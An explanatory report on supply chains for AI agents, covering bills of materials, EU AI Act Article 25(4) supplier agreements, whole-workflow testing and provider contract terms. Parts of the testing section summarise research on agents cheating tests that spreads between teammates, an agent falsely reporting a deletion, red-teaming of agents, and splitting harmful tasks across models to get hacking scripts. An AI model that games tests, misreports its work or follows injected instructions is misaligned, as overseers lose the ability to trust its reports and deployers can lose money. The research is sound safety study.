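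In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a voluntary list of what an SBOM for an AI system should add. The list covers models and their known weaknesses, training data, the flow of data between components, infrastructure, security controls and performance. It gives the interfaces of external services as an example under data flow, so the invoice agent's directory and bank could be listed there. The group considered adding an AI system's level of autonomy, which it thought relevant to agents, but left it out, partly because countries may treat autonomy differently. A company could therefore complete the G7 list for the invoice agent without mentioning that the agent pays up to €10,000 on its own.

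Dutta and Moharir tried to measure how much such lists leave out. They took 13 open-source agents and 52 risk scenarios, such as an agent with too much access to a cloud account, and checked whether each type of inventory had the fields a reviewer would need to notice the risk. A conventional SBOM covered 10.5% of the applicable risk categories, an AI bill of materials 20.9%, and their own form 100%. The 100% means little, because the same people chose the categories and designed the form. The low scores are more informative, since the older formats lack fields for approvals and the scope of logins. The study compared only the forms and did not test whether reviewers using the longer one catch more problems.

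Their form is also useful for comparing versions. Dutta and Moharir made 33 changes to the inventories, such as adding a tool or removing an approval step, and their program correctly identified every one. But it can only find changes that somebody has written down.

A more basic problem is that a fixed list can go out of date while an agent is running. The maker of a program normally produces an SBOM when it releases a version. This already works poorly for cloud services, which change so often that, as CISA points out, a new list for every change could overwhelm both the sender and the recipient. An agent with web access can also consult a service that was on nobody's list when the run began. That service may affect more than the agent's facts. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that a connected tool server can insert new instructions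 into what the model reads. It proposes an "agent bill of materials" that would list such servers along with prompts and starting memory, but only as a concept, with no working tool.

Another approach is to discover dependencies while the software runs. *SBOMs into Agentic AIBOMs* (2026) describes a system that does this with AI agents and reports that the system captured the dependencies of several data-analysis programs more faithfully than established tools. The wholesaler would learn which services its agent had used, but only after the agent had relied on them.

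For open-ended tools, a company has to list the permission rather than the supplier. An entry might say "web search: any public site, read only, suppliers unknown" and name an owner who compares it from time to time with the live record of what the agent did. For an agent that pays invoices, it is better to switch web search off and record that in the entry.

### What suppliers publish

Only suppliers can fill in many of the unknowns in an inventory. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined how much the makers of 30 prominent agents disclose publicly. They started with 95 candidates and kept general-purpose products that anyone could obtain, could act with little supervision, and either attracted wide public interest or came from a major company. Thirteen were platforms for automating business work, twelve were chat products with tools, and five operated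 a web browser.

For each agent, the researchers tried to fill in 45 fields from public documents, up to 31 December 2025. A second researcher checked every entry. The companies then had four weeks to send corrections, but fewer than a quarter responded, and only four made substantive comments.

The researchers found no information for 227 of the 1,350 entries, or about 17%. Gaps were much more common in the entries on safety, evaluation and social impact, where 135 of 240 (56%) were blank. Business platforms lacked 66% of these entries, compared with 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat products. Companies that buy agents for their own operations therefore had the least information on these topics.

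The makers of 25 of the 30 agents had published no results from their own safety tests. Only four agents had a system card (a published report on testing) that covered the agent itself and not just the model inside it. An agent's tools and permissions affect what it does, so a report on the model alone can give a buyer false confidence. HubSpot has disclosed that an outside firm ran security tests on its Breeze agents, but Staufer and colleagues found neither the methods nor the results.

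A blank in the Index means the researchers found no public information, but the company may still have done the tests. Business customers can often see more after signing a confidentiality agreement. The Index also leaves out specialised products (such as an agent that only pays invoices) and most small makers, and it is now almost a year old. It is best read as a measure of what a buyer could have learned before talking to a salesperson. It is mildly encouraging that nearly all the agents ran on OpenAI's, Anthropic's or Google's models, because better documents from those three companies would help many integrators.

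### Article 25(4): a written agreement

Article 25(4) of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to make a written agreement with any third party that supplies "an AI system, AI model, tools, services, components, or processes" used in it. The agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply with the Act. The amended text is on the *Article 25* page of the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk.

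The paragraph does not specify what the information should include, beyond referring to the "generally acknowledged state of the art", or what happens if the two companies cannot agree. The AI Office, the Commission body that oversees general-purpose AI models, may publish voluntary model contract terms. Until it does, a small integrator has to work out for itself what to ask for.

Anyone who offers tools, services, processes or components to the public under a free and open-source licence is exempt from this requirement. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 89*, the law should encourage these developers to publish documentation but not oblige them to assist every company that uses their work. The exemption does not cover general-purpose AI models. Read literally, the law requires a company that downloads an open general-purpose model for a high-risk system to have a written agreement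 with the model's maker, which may never have heard of the company. The licence is a kind of agreement, but it seldom obliges the maker to help.

None of this applies to the invoice agent, which is not high-risk, so the CV-ranking tool is a better example. A software company built the tool on another firm's office platform, which we can assume runs on a third company's model. The software company needs an agreement with the platform firm, but what it needs from the model provider is less clear.

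### Directly, or link by link

*Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) describes two ways of sharing the information. Schnurr wrote it for CERRE, a Brussels think tank, shortly before the July amendment, which left most of this problem unchanged.

Under the direct arrangement, each supplier reports to the provider of the high-risk system, so the software company hears from the platform firm and the model provider separately. This fits the wording of Article 25(4), which mentions only agreements between the high-risk provider and its suppliers. It also preserves detail, because the people who tested the model can answer questions from the people who rank CVs.

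A company can't sign an agreement with a supplier it has not identified, and the number of agreements grows quickly. Suppose the platform uses eight suppliers, and a hundred companies build high-risk tools on it. If every company deals with every supplier and with the platform firm, they need 900 agreements. If information passes through the platform firm, 108 are enough.

Schnurr prefers this link-by-link arrangement. The model provider informs the platform firm, which passes on what matters to the software company. Each company deals only with its existing contract partners, and when the platform firm changes its model, it knows first and can tell its customers. Schnurr finds some support in a recital that refers to inputs "incorporated by the provider into the AI system", which suggests that the duty covers only what the provider itself put in.

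But information can get lost on the way. The platform firm may learn that the model favours whichever document it reads first and consider this unimportant, because most of its customers use the platform to summarise meetings. It would have to know about the CV-ranking tool to see why the finding matters. The legal basis is also weak. As Schnurr acknowledges, Article 25(4) specifies almost nothing about what the platform firm can demand from the model provider on a customer's behalf, so what each firm can obtain depends on its contract with its supplier.

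The link-by-link arrangement is probably the only practical one for routine documentation. It would work better if the software company also had a named contact at the model provider whom it could approach directly about a serious problem. A small company will struggle to negotiate even that with a large model provider, and Schnurr concedes that unequal bargaining power limits what contracts can do.

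### What suppliers would need to share

Schnurr lists what suppliers might contribute to each duty of a high-risk provider. The table applies his categories to the CV-ranking tool, using invented examples.

| Provider's duty | Information from suppliers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Intended purpose, known risks, safeguards, scope of testing | The platform firm has never tested the ranking of people |
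| Data quality | Type of data, quality checks, gaps, results of bias tests | The training data included few CVs from people over 60 |
| Accuracy and security | Typical performance, what makes it worse, vulnerabilities | Rankings become unreliable above 50 CVs |
| Record-keeping | Which logs exist and who can see them | The cloud host deletes its logs after 30 days |
| Monitoring after sale | Changes, newly found risks, updates | A new model version arrives next month |
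| Reporting serious incidents | Incidents in other systems that use the same part | Another firm's tool rejected every applicant with a career break |

The software company could ask for some of this, such as the logs it knows it needs. It could hardly ask about an unannounced change of model or a weakness it has no reason to suspect, so an agreement also has to oblige the supplier to volunteer certain information. The supplier then has to keep an up-to-date list of customers to notify. In the invoice case, the model provider would have had to volunteer that its model tended to treat data from tools as trusted.

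For models, Schnurr suggests starting from the documentation template in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which providers can already use to meet their Article 53 duty. Because the template is meant for all general-purpose models, a builder of high-risk systems will usually need more information than it contains.

### A web service that does not know an agent is calling

In the hardest of Schnurr's scenarios, an agent calls outside web services while it runs. Suppose the CV-ranking agent looks up applicants for nursing jobs in a public register of qualified nurses. The agent and the register are connected only for the few seconds of the search. The register's operator doesn't know that a high-risk system is using its data, and the software company may not know which register the agent chose.

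A written agreement is hardly possible here. The open-source exception does not help either because, as Schnurr points out, a free service may not have an open-source licence. On a strict reading of the duty, the software company may be in breach whenever its agent consults a new site. Schnurr would avoid this by limiting the duty to suppliers that have a direct contract with the high-risk provider about that system.

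That seems fair to the register's operator, but it doesn't help the nurses. If the register is updated only once a month, a newly qualified nurse will appear to have no qualification, and the agent may rank her last. The operator knows about the delay but doesn't know that it matters. Only the software company can do much about this. It could restrict the agent to registers the company has checked, or have the agent ask a person when an entry is missing.

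It would help a little if agents identified themselves. Staufer and colleagues found that the makers of only 7 of the 30 agents published the stable identifiers a website needs to recognise them, while 6 agents presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. Only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically, which lets a website confirm where they came from. The register's operator could learn from a signature only which product was calling, not that somebody's job application depended on the answer.

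### Information flowing back to the model provider

Suppliers also need to hear from the companies that use their products. A model provider sees how its model behaves in tests and, to some extent, in the requests it receives, but the wholesaler sees what happens to the money. If the wholesaler told the integrator that the agent had paid six invoices to a newly changed account, and the integrator passed this on, the model provider could look for the same weakness elsewhere and warn other customers.

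The Act provides for only part of this route. A deployer of a high-risk system must report certain risks to the system's provider, and the provider's monitoring may draw on data from deployers. But Article 25(4) covers help given to the provider of the high-risk system, and does not require that provider to send anything back to the company that made the model. Schnurr recommends that agreements cover both directions.

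Staufer and colleagues found that 18 of the 30 agents already had a bug bounty or another programme for reporting vulnerabilities. These programmes mostly deal with security flaws, though. The model in the invoice case followed its instructions using a false account number, without being hacked, so a report of that might well end up in a customer-service queue.

Deployers also have reasons to withhold information. A useful report may contain suppliers' names, bank details or an embarrassing mistake, and may later become evidence against the company that sent it. Jenkins and colleagues warn that the records needed to trace an agent's errors can become a form of surveillance, and suggest disclosing only selected parts of them. In this case, the model provider would need to know that the account number was new and that the agent did not question it, but not whose account it was.

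### Trade secrets

Suppliers object that all this could expose their trade secrets. Schnurr mentions source code, model weights (the numbers that training produces) and internal documentation, and says even performance figures can be commercially sensitive. Under a recital to the Act, the duty to inform should not compromise intellectual property or trade secrets. The article itself is less clear, because paragraph 5 in the AI Act Service Desk's text protects trade secrets under paragraphs 2 and 3 but does not mention paragraph 4. Paragraph 3 contains no duty to share information, so the omission of paragraph 4 may be a numbering mistake. A supplier could still rely on the recital and on general trade-secret law.

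Schnurr responds that the channel should depend on how sensitive the information is. A supplier can publish what its product is for and how it broadly works. It can share test methods and performance figures with individual customers under a confidentiality agreement. The most sensitive material, such as details of an unrepaired vulnerability, could go to a regulator or an independent expert, who would check it and report only a conclusion.

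This last channel has drawbacks. Article 25(4) describes the duty as owed to the high-risk provider, so, as Schnurr says, showing the material to a regulator instead would need further guidance. The provider would also have to rely on a conclusion it cannot examine, reached by someone who may not know how the provider uses the product. For example, an expert might reasonably judge a model safe for office work without considering its use on nurses' job applications.

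A supplier can also disclose a useful fact without revealing the secret behind it. Dutta and Moharir's form, for example, can hold a hash of the agent's instructions, a short code computed from the text that changes whenever the text does. The wholesaler could then see that the integrator had changed the instructions, and ask why, without reading them. CISA's guidance requires the author of an SBOM to state whether a missing item is unknown or deliberately withheld, so the recipient at least knows whether it is worth asking again. The guidance also lets the recipient treat the list as incomplete if the author withholds essential details.

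Much of what integrators need to know is not much of a trade secret. A competitor would learn almost nothing about how to build a model from the fact that it seldom questions data from its tools. A fraudster could exploit that fact, so the provider has good reason to share it only in confidence, but little reason to withhold it from the company designing the safeguards.

### Burdens on low-risk suppliers

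The other main objection is cost. A company that sells translation software or a postcode lookup could receive long questionnaires from every customer with a high-risk product, and might stop serving those customers. Schnurr worries about this particularly in fields like medicine, where high-risk systems can also do a lot of good.

He replies that a supplier should have to answer only requests that are necessary for a specific duty under the Act, and should have to disclose more the more its product affects the risks of the finished system. The supplier of a postcode lookup would then have to tell the CV-ranking company very little, while the platform firm would have to tell it a great deal. He adds that publishing the general information once would save suppliers from answering the same question many times.

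Schnurr would also let suppliers rule out high-risk uses in their terms. Article 25(2) already lets a system's original provider do this, but Article 25(4) has no such provision, so it is uncertain whether the platform firm could avoid an agreement in the same way. To prevent abuse, he would disregard the exclusion if the supplier had a contract concerning the high-risk system and had knowingly accepted that use, for example by advertising its product to recruiters.

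The first two replies are convincing, but the exclusion is riskier. If most platform firms added the sentence to their standard terms, companies building high-risk systems would have few suppliers willing to tell them anything. Schnurr expects commercial pressure to encourage suppliers to share information, because builders will prefer suppliers that help them comply. He reports that builders are already asking suppliers for clarity, but gives no figures on how many requests suppliers receive or what it costs to answer them. CERRE's members, including Microsoft, Apple and Booking.com, supported the series in which the paper appeared. They were not responsible for the paper's contents, but several of its recommendations would suit large suppliers.

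If a supplier refuses to answer, a builder can still look for another supplier or limit what the supplied part is allowed to do. Schnurr notes that the builder can also, in principle, test the finished system's performance without the supplier's help, although it will then be harder to work out why something failed.

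## Testing the whole workflow for risks its parts do not show

Integrators need to run the finished agent and see what it does, even when their suppliers are helpful, because a workflow can be unsafe even if every part has passed its own tests. An integrator can still do this when its suppliers won't answer its questions.

### Why the results for each part do not add up

Suppose a job has four steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds 98% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all four succeed is 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98, or about 92%. Almost 8 jobs in 100 fail, although no supplier has a failure rate above 2%. An agent that takes twenty such steps finishes about 67% of its jobs.

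In practice, steps rarely fail independently. If all four steps use the same model, they may fail on the same jobs, such as invoices in a language the model reads badly. At the extreme, if all four fail on the same 2% of jobs, the workflow succeeds 98% of the time. If no two steps fail on the same job, it succeeds 92% of the time, about the same as if they failed independently. In a simple sequence, a shared weakness therefore doesn't lower the overall success rate and may raise it.

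A weakness shared by two steps is dangerous when one step is meant to check the other. Two independent checks that each miss 2% of fraudulent invoices together let through only 4 in 10,000. If both checks run on the same model and miss the same invoices, they let through 200 in 10,000. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) call this "monoculture collapse" in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*.

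A workflow can also do much worse than 92%, because the 98% figures may not hold inside it. Each supplier tested its step on inputs it chose, but in the workflow each later step receives whatever the previous one produced. If the last three steps are only 90% reliable on such inputs, the whole job succeeds about 71% of the time. Feedback can lower the figure further, as when an agent saves a wrong result in its memory and relies on it in later jobs. Feedback can also raise it. If a final check caught three quarters of the failed jobs and had them rerun once, success would rise from 92% to nearly 98%. Nobody can tell from the suppliers' figures which of these will happen.

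A workflow can also fail when every step is perfectly reliable. In the invoice case, every part worked as designed and the money still went to a fraudster. Reid and colleagues write that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents", and they were considering only the easier situation, in which one organisation controls all the agents.

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) gave an early demonstration involving deliberate misuse in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*. They split a harmful task into pieces, sending the difficult but harmless ones to a strong model that refuses malicious requests and the easy but malicious ones to a weaker model that is less likely to refuse. The combination produced hacking scripts and manipulative tweets at much higher rates than either model alone. The strong model never produced anything malicious, so testing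 it alone would have found nothing wrong.

### A permitted update in a hospital

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a hypothetical hospital where four AI systems from different vendors are used over the course of a patient's surgery.

- System A estimates, before the operation, the patient's risk of dying within 30 days or having a major complication.
- System B suggests doses of anaesthetic during the operation, and is more cautious with patients whom A rates as high-risk.
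- System C monitors vital signs on the ward. It raises the alarm sooner for A's high-risk patients and later for low-risk ones, to spare the nurses false alarms.
- System D helps to allocate beds and decide who can go home, partly from C's estimate of whether a patient is deteriorating.

Each system has passed its own legal assessment and works acceptably by itself. The vendor of A then recalibrates it on a larger and more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The vendor had declared this kind of update in advance, so it probably isn't a substantial modification and needs no new assessment.

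But the vendors of B and C validated their systems against the old scores. Suppose A would once have rated a 78-year-old woman as high-risk and now correctly rates her as medium-risk. C's vendor set the alarm threshold for medium-risk patients when most of them were younger, so C may raise the alarm too late for her. D, receiving a low estimate of deterioration from C, may suggest sending her home. The improvement to A may therefore put her in more danger, even though the other three systems have not changed.

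Schnurr says it is unclear where the law should locate the modification in such a case, or how it should divide responsibility. He suggests that regulators could periodically reassess whether small updates have added up to a substantial one. That would not obviously help here, because a single update was enough to cause harm and the harm arises in another vendor's product. Only the hospital has all four systems. It could test them together on past patients' records before accepting the update, if its contract with A's vendor lets it wait.

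The hospital is imaginary, but researchers have observed the effect. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (2021) describes photo-captioning software in which one component detected objects and another turned the list into a sentence. When researchers corrected the detector's mistakes, the software added a person who wasn't there to its caption for a picture of a teddy bear. In *Fixes That Fail*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) found that improving one model in a system that detects cars and pedestrians could make later models worse, even after the researchers retrained them. They explain that this can happen when two models feed a third, because improving one until it gives the same answers as the other removes a source of independent information for the third.

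### Cheating that spreads between agents

Interactions can also change how a model behaves. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six commercial models and 20,111 agents, counting each working session as one agent. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one automatic test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. Their instructions forbade them to write code just to satisfy a test. They could submit correct code and fail, report the faulty test, or cheat by writing code that returned whatever answer the test expected.

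Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then gave agents a shared record of their teammates' submissions, each labelled as accepted or rejected. When the record included an accepted cheat, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% when it showed only honest work. The model and the rule against cheating were the same in both groups. A company that had tested this model only by itself would have badly underestimated how often it cheats after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted.

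In the first round, when the record was empty and agents had no example to copy, 33% of agents in teams cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 agents working alone with that sentence in their instructions, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents that had an empty team record but not the sentence. An integrator could easily add such a sentence to explain how its system works, and the model provider would never see it.

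Rejecting the cheats gave only partial protection. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record cheated anyway. Warnings worked better if they came early. After an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, but 82% copied one marked as accepted in the record.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see six neighbours' work, and planted one persistent cheater in each network. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, against 2% of the others. These groups were not assigned at random, so part of the gap may have other causes. The experiments that changed only one label are stronger evidence. When the networks moved on to a second problem, however, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

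The choice of model mattered a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another team's finding that the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so this result doesn't show that Claude models are generally immune. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and all the tasks were programming problems, so it is unclear whether a payment agent would copy another agent that had split a large invoice to stay under an approval limit. An integrator whose agents share a log could find out by planting an entry about such a split in a test copy.

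### Six agents in a live laboratory

In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues used a much looser design. In February 2026 they ran six agents on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a model to email, chat, files and a computer's command line. Four agents used the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks, twenty researchers tried to make the agents misbehave. The paper describes eleven cases where something went wrong and five where the agents mostly resisted.

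Several of the failures required more than one agent or company. A researcher asked two agents to keep replying to each other, and they did so for at least nine days. They used only about 60,000 tokens (the fragments of text that models process), but nobody had given either agent a reason to stop. Another researcher persuaded an agent to follow a list of rules in an online document that the researcher could edit. The agent later sent the link to a second agent without being asked. In a third case, an agent's answers about Hong Kong politics repeatedly broke off with "unknown error". Shapira and colleagues attribute this to the model provider's service, but the person running the agent saw only the error.

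In the closest parallel to the invoice fraud, a researcher emailed two agents, claiming to be their real owner and saying that an impostor had taken over the owner's chat account. Both agents correctly rejected the claim, but they checked it by asking the chat account, which an impostor would have controlled, and then took each other's agreement as further confirmation. A second agent that checked invoices against the same supplier directory would likewise add no protection, because it would find the fraudster's account number there and approve the payment.

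The study by Shapira and colleagues shows why a test should check what an agent actually did as well as what it reported. One agent reported that it had deleted a secret email when it had only wiped its own local mail settings, and the message was still in the mailbox. A tester who relied on the agent's report would have recorded a success. The researchers did not set out to measure how often agents fail. Their agents were early prototypes with very broad permissions, and newer models have since replaced the ones they used.

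### Tracing a failure to its source

When a whole-workflow test fails, someone has to find which part to fix. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems, and experts marked the component responsible and the decisive step in each. An AI investigator given the complete record of a run and the task's correct answer identified the right component 65.9% of the time and the right step 30.3% of the time. Letting it rerun parts of the job raised the figure for steps to 33.3%.

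Accuracy fell sharply when the investigator lacked the inputs to each step and the details of how the system was set up. It then found the right component 54% of the time and the right step 17% of the time. An integrator is in roughly this position when it can see what another company's sub-agent returned but not what the sub-agent read.

*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on an older set of records that mostly lack those inputs. The models found the right step in 43–52% of short runs, which averaged nine steps, and in 25–39% of long ones, which averaged 29. Random guessing would have found it about 11% and 3% of the time, so the models are useful but far from dependable. They identified the responsible agent 57–82% of the time. The long set was also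 small. Its percentages are all multiples of 1/28, which suggests that it had 28 runs and that each one moves a score by almost four points.

The decisive step is hard to identify partly because people disagree about what counts as one. When Chen and colleagues' experts each chose the decisive step independently, their agreement was 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Definitions differ too. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the earliest error whose correction would have saved the run, but acknowledges that there may be several such errors. Chen and colleagues instead blame a later checker if its job was to catch the mistake. If the invoice agent had included a checking component from another company, these two rules could have pointed to different companies for the same €48,000. Identifying a decisive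 step helps an engineer decide where to look, but it is weak evidence of who should pay.

### What the laboratory leaves out

In each of these experiments, one research team could inspect the whole system. In a commercial chain, companies keep separate logs and can't rerun each other's services, so tracing a failure is probably harder. But an invoice agent usually has far fewer permissions than the agents in Shapira and colleagues' laboratory, and a business that loses money has a reason to fix the cause.

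The researchers also chose conditions likely to produce failures, so their percentages can't serve as estimates for purchasing or recruitment agents. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) cites a broader collection of more than 1,600 recorded runs of multi-agent systems, in which poor coordination and design did as much harm as errors by individual models. That collection doesn't include figures for business losses either. A company that wants to know how often its own workflow fails will have to test it.

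### Running the test

No company in the chain is an obvious choice to run the test. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* that in open markets for agent components, everyone benefits from tests of combinations but whoever runs them bears the cost, so each company does best by leaving the job to others. The deployer has the most to lose and is the only party that knows its own limits and exceptions, but a small wholesaler can't build a test system. A sensible division is for the integrator to build and run the test with the wholesaler's real settings, and for the wholesaler to decide which outcomes are unacceptable and approve the results. The hospital would have to organise the test itself, because nobody sold the four systems as a set.

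The test could proceed as follows.

1. The deployer lists outcomes that must not happen, in business terms, such as "no money goes to a recently changed account until someone has telephoned the supplier".
2. The integrator sets up a copy of the workflow with the real instructions, tools and approval rules, and the exact model version that will go live. Stand-ins replace the bank and the supplier directory, so that no money moves and nobody has to plant false data in a live service.
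3. The testers supply normal inputs, then false, outdated and missing ones, with amounts just below and just above each limit.
4. They judge each run by what reached the stand-in bank, whatever the agent reports.
5. They repeat each case, and the agent does not go live if any unacceptable outcome occurs.
6. The deployer starts with a few low-value invoices and expands from there. Reid and colleagues likewise recommend exposing a system to real consequences in stages.

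The testers need access that no single company has. The integrator controls the agent's instructions and usually its logs, the wholesaler has to supply its approval rules and some old invoices, and the model provider has to let the integrator keep the model version constant. The data service should at least explain how it verifies a change of account, because testing with a stand-in directory can't reveal a weakness in the real one.

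Repeating each test matters because a model can respond differently to the same input. If a case passes five times out of five, the true failure rate could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. Sixty runs without a failure lower that limit to about 5%, and 300 lower it to 1%. For a rule that must never fail, it takes less work to put the rule in ordinary software, which behaves the same way each time, and test that.

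Model providers can do some of this testing in advance by measuring how often a model questions suspicious data from a tool or copies another agent's cheating, and giving integrators the results. But they can't test a €10,000 limit if they don't know it exists. Schnurr notes that a provider serving many customers through an automated connection may be unable to monitor what they all build.

### When to test again

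*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends repeating a fixed set of tests whenever the model, its provider, the instructions or the search method changes, or when the documents the system uses undergo a major update. An agent should also be retested when its tools or permissions change.

| Change | Who usually makes it | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model or model version | Model provider or integrator | Everything |
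| New instructions, tool or sub-agent | Integrator or deployer | Every case that ends in a payment or another action that is hard to undo |
| New format or checking procedure in a data source | Tool provider | Every case that uses that source |
| New approval limit or wider permissions | Deployer | Cases around the old and new limits |
| None that anyone has announced | Unknown | A short set of important cases, every week or so |

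All the tests are worth repeating even when a provider describes its new model as better. When *AstaBench* (2025) compared agents on scientific tasks, switching to GPT-5 significantly improved a general-purpose agent but made a more specialised one notably worse. One possible reason is that GPT-5's developers had tuned it for the more common way of building agents. *MuninAI* (2026) describes software for research groups and supplies the tests with it, so that each group can repeat them on the model it chooses.

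The last row of the table covers changes that providers make without a new version number. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites Anthropic's account of three faults in 2025. One of them misrouted up to 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests, although customers had not changed how they called the model. Chishti and colleagues propose that deployers set a separate pass mark for each kind of risk and block any update that misses one, so that a better average can't hide a new security flaw.

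Chishti and colleagues tried this with 25 prompts on seven Claude models. Database and login code stayed fairly stable across models, while output in fixed formats often changed. One piece of code passed every test one day and failed a security test the next. The cause might be a silent update or just the model's normal variation. They acknowledge that they chose their pass marks by intuition and that nobody yet knows how many repeats are enough.

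*A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026), written for industrial plants, recommends recording the model version with every decision and replaying past faults after each update. *Recursive Governance* (2026) goes further and recommends suspending an agent as soon as its provider releases a new version, until it passes its tests again. That is reasonable for the wholesaler if its clerks can pay invoices by hand for a few days. Otherwise, it is better to stay on the old version during the tests. Whether the wholesaler can do so depends on how much notice the contract guarantees.

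### The test that would have caught the six payments

Most of the tests that a careful company might run on the invoice agent would have missed the fraud.

| Test | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, told to use the account number in the directory | It uses that number | Pass |
| Directory alone, asked for the number on file | It returns the number on file | Pass |
| Approval rule alone, with payments of €8,000 and €12,000 | It holds the larger one for a person | Pass |
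| Whole workflow, true data, six invoices for €8,000 | The supplier receives €48,000 | Pass |
| Whole workflow, changed account, one invoice for €12,000 | The payment waits for a person | Pass |
| Whole workflow, changed account, six invoices for €8,000 | The wrong account receives €48,000 | Fail |

The fifth test is the most misleading because it looks like a fraud test, but the agent stops only because of the payment amount. The person who approves the payment might not notice the new account number either.

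The testers could have found this fraud without thinking of it in advance. The invoice agent's inventory lists nine parts, which form 84 possible groups of three, but only 28 of those groups include the bank connection, where the damage occurs. For each of the 28, the testers could ask which information an outsider can alter, falsify it, and send through several payments just below the limit. The directory would be among the first things they falsified.

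They should not be reassured if the model sometimes objects. Suppose it questions a changed account half the time. If its decisions on the six invoices were independent, it would question at least one of them in 98% of cases. But the invoices look almost identical and go to the same model, so it may well treat them all alike, and the wholesaler could lose the full amount nearly half the time. A fixed rule that holds any payment to a recently changed account is safer.

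After adding that rule, the integrator should rerun the failed test and add one in which the supplier really has changed banks, because an agent that never paid anyone would pass the first test. In the second test, the agent should hold the payments until a clerk confirms the new account number by telephone, and then pay.

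## Agreeing contract terms on changes, audits and losses

An integrator can retest its agent before a model changes only if it knows the change is coming. For an agent outside the high-risk class, getting that notice usually depends on a contract. In the invoice case, the wholesaler has a contract with the integrator, which has another with the model provider. The integrator can't safely promise the wholesaler more than it gets from its own suppliers, so the model provider's terms affect the wholesaler too.

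The table compares the standard terms of two model providers and one agent platform. It uses the version of Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* online on 23 November 2026, Salesforce's *Main Services Agreement* of 1 June 2026, which applies to its Agentforce agents, and OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025. OpenAI replaced that agreement on 1 January 2026, but according to ConductAtlas, a website that archives companies' terms, the new one has the same liability cap and the same right to leave after a cut in service. Large customers can often negotiate better terms.

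| Term | Anthropic | OpenAI | Salesforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warranty | None on quality; sold "as is" | Works materially as its documentation describes | The same, but the only remedy is to leave and recover unused prepaid fees |
| Changes | New terms apply 30 days after notice | Notice if an update materially reduces functionality | No material decrease in overall functionality |
| Customer's right to inspect | None in the main terms | A copy of the latest security audit, once a year | None in the main agreement |
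| Claims the supplier covers | Intellectual property only | Intellectual property only | Intellectual property only |
| Claims the customer covers | Those about its inputs or prohibited uses | Those about its applications, its content or misuse | Those about its data or misuse |
| Liability cap | 12 months' fees, except for the claims above | 12 months' fees, except for the claims above and gross negligence or wilful misconduct | 12 months' fees, with no exception for the claims above |

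### Permitted uses

Model providers can easily pass restrictions on use down to deployers through contracts. Salesforce's *Einstein Platform Notices and License Information* (2026) makes Agentforce customers responsible for complying with the usage policies of OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and Google, depending on which model the agent uses. A breach can lead to suspension, so an agent may stop working because of a policy written by a company its user has never dealt with. Law Insider's *Common use of Anthropic Clause in Contracts* reproduces a clause from three software contracts that binds the customer to the "most current version" of Anthropic's terms, so the customer accepts future changes before seeing them.

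These policies also change. ConductAtlas found that in October 2026 Google Cloud extended its restrictions, including a ban on high-risk activities, to AI agents. Somebody therefore has to reread the policies from time to time, and the integrator should get written approval for the wholesaler's exact use if there is any doubt that the policies allow it.

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, specifically cover its own agents, called Dots, and related features. The customer is responsible for their actions and payments, and must set limits, monitor its accounts and raise errors with its bank. If the wholesaler had used one of these agents to pay its invoices, it would have struggled to recover any of the €48,000 from OpenAI.

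### Notice of changes and retirement

A provider can also withdraw a model altogether. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice before a publicly released model is retired. Requests to a retired model fail. Anthropic gave about six months' notice for Claude 2 and Claude Opus 3 in 2025, but between 60 and 62 days in each of its five announcements in 2026. When two models were about to be retired in June, the automation company Make warned its customers, in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026*, that any workflow still using them would fail.

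Sixty days' notice of a model's retirement is enough to retest an invoice agent if the integrator hears on the first day and has staff available. The wholesaler may hear much later, because Anthropic emails customers that use the model directly but tells those on cloud platforms to check the dates themselves. Amazon's Bedrock service and one of Google's set their own retirement dates. The promise of 60 days' notice is in the product documentation, not the main terms. Under the main terms, Anthropic may end the whole contract on 30 days' notice. It may suspend the service sooner, for instance if supplying a customer would materially raise its costs, and it accepts no liability for the consequences.

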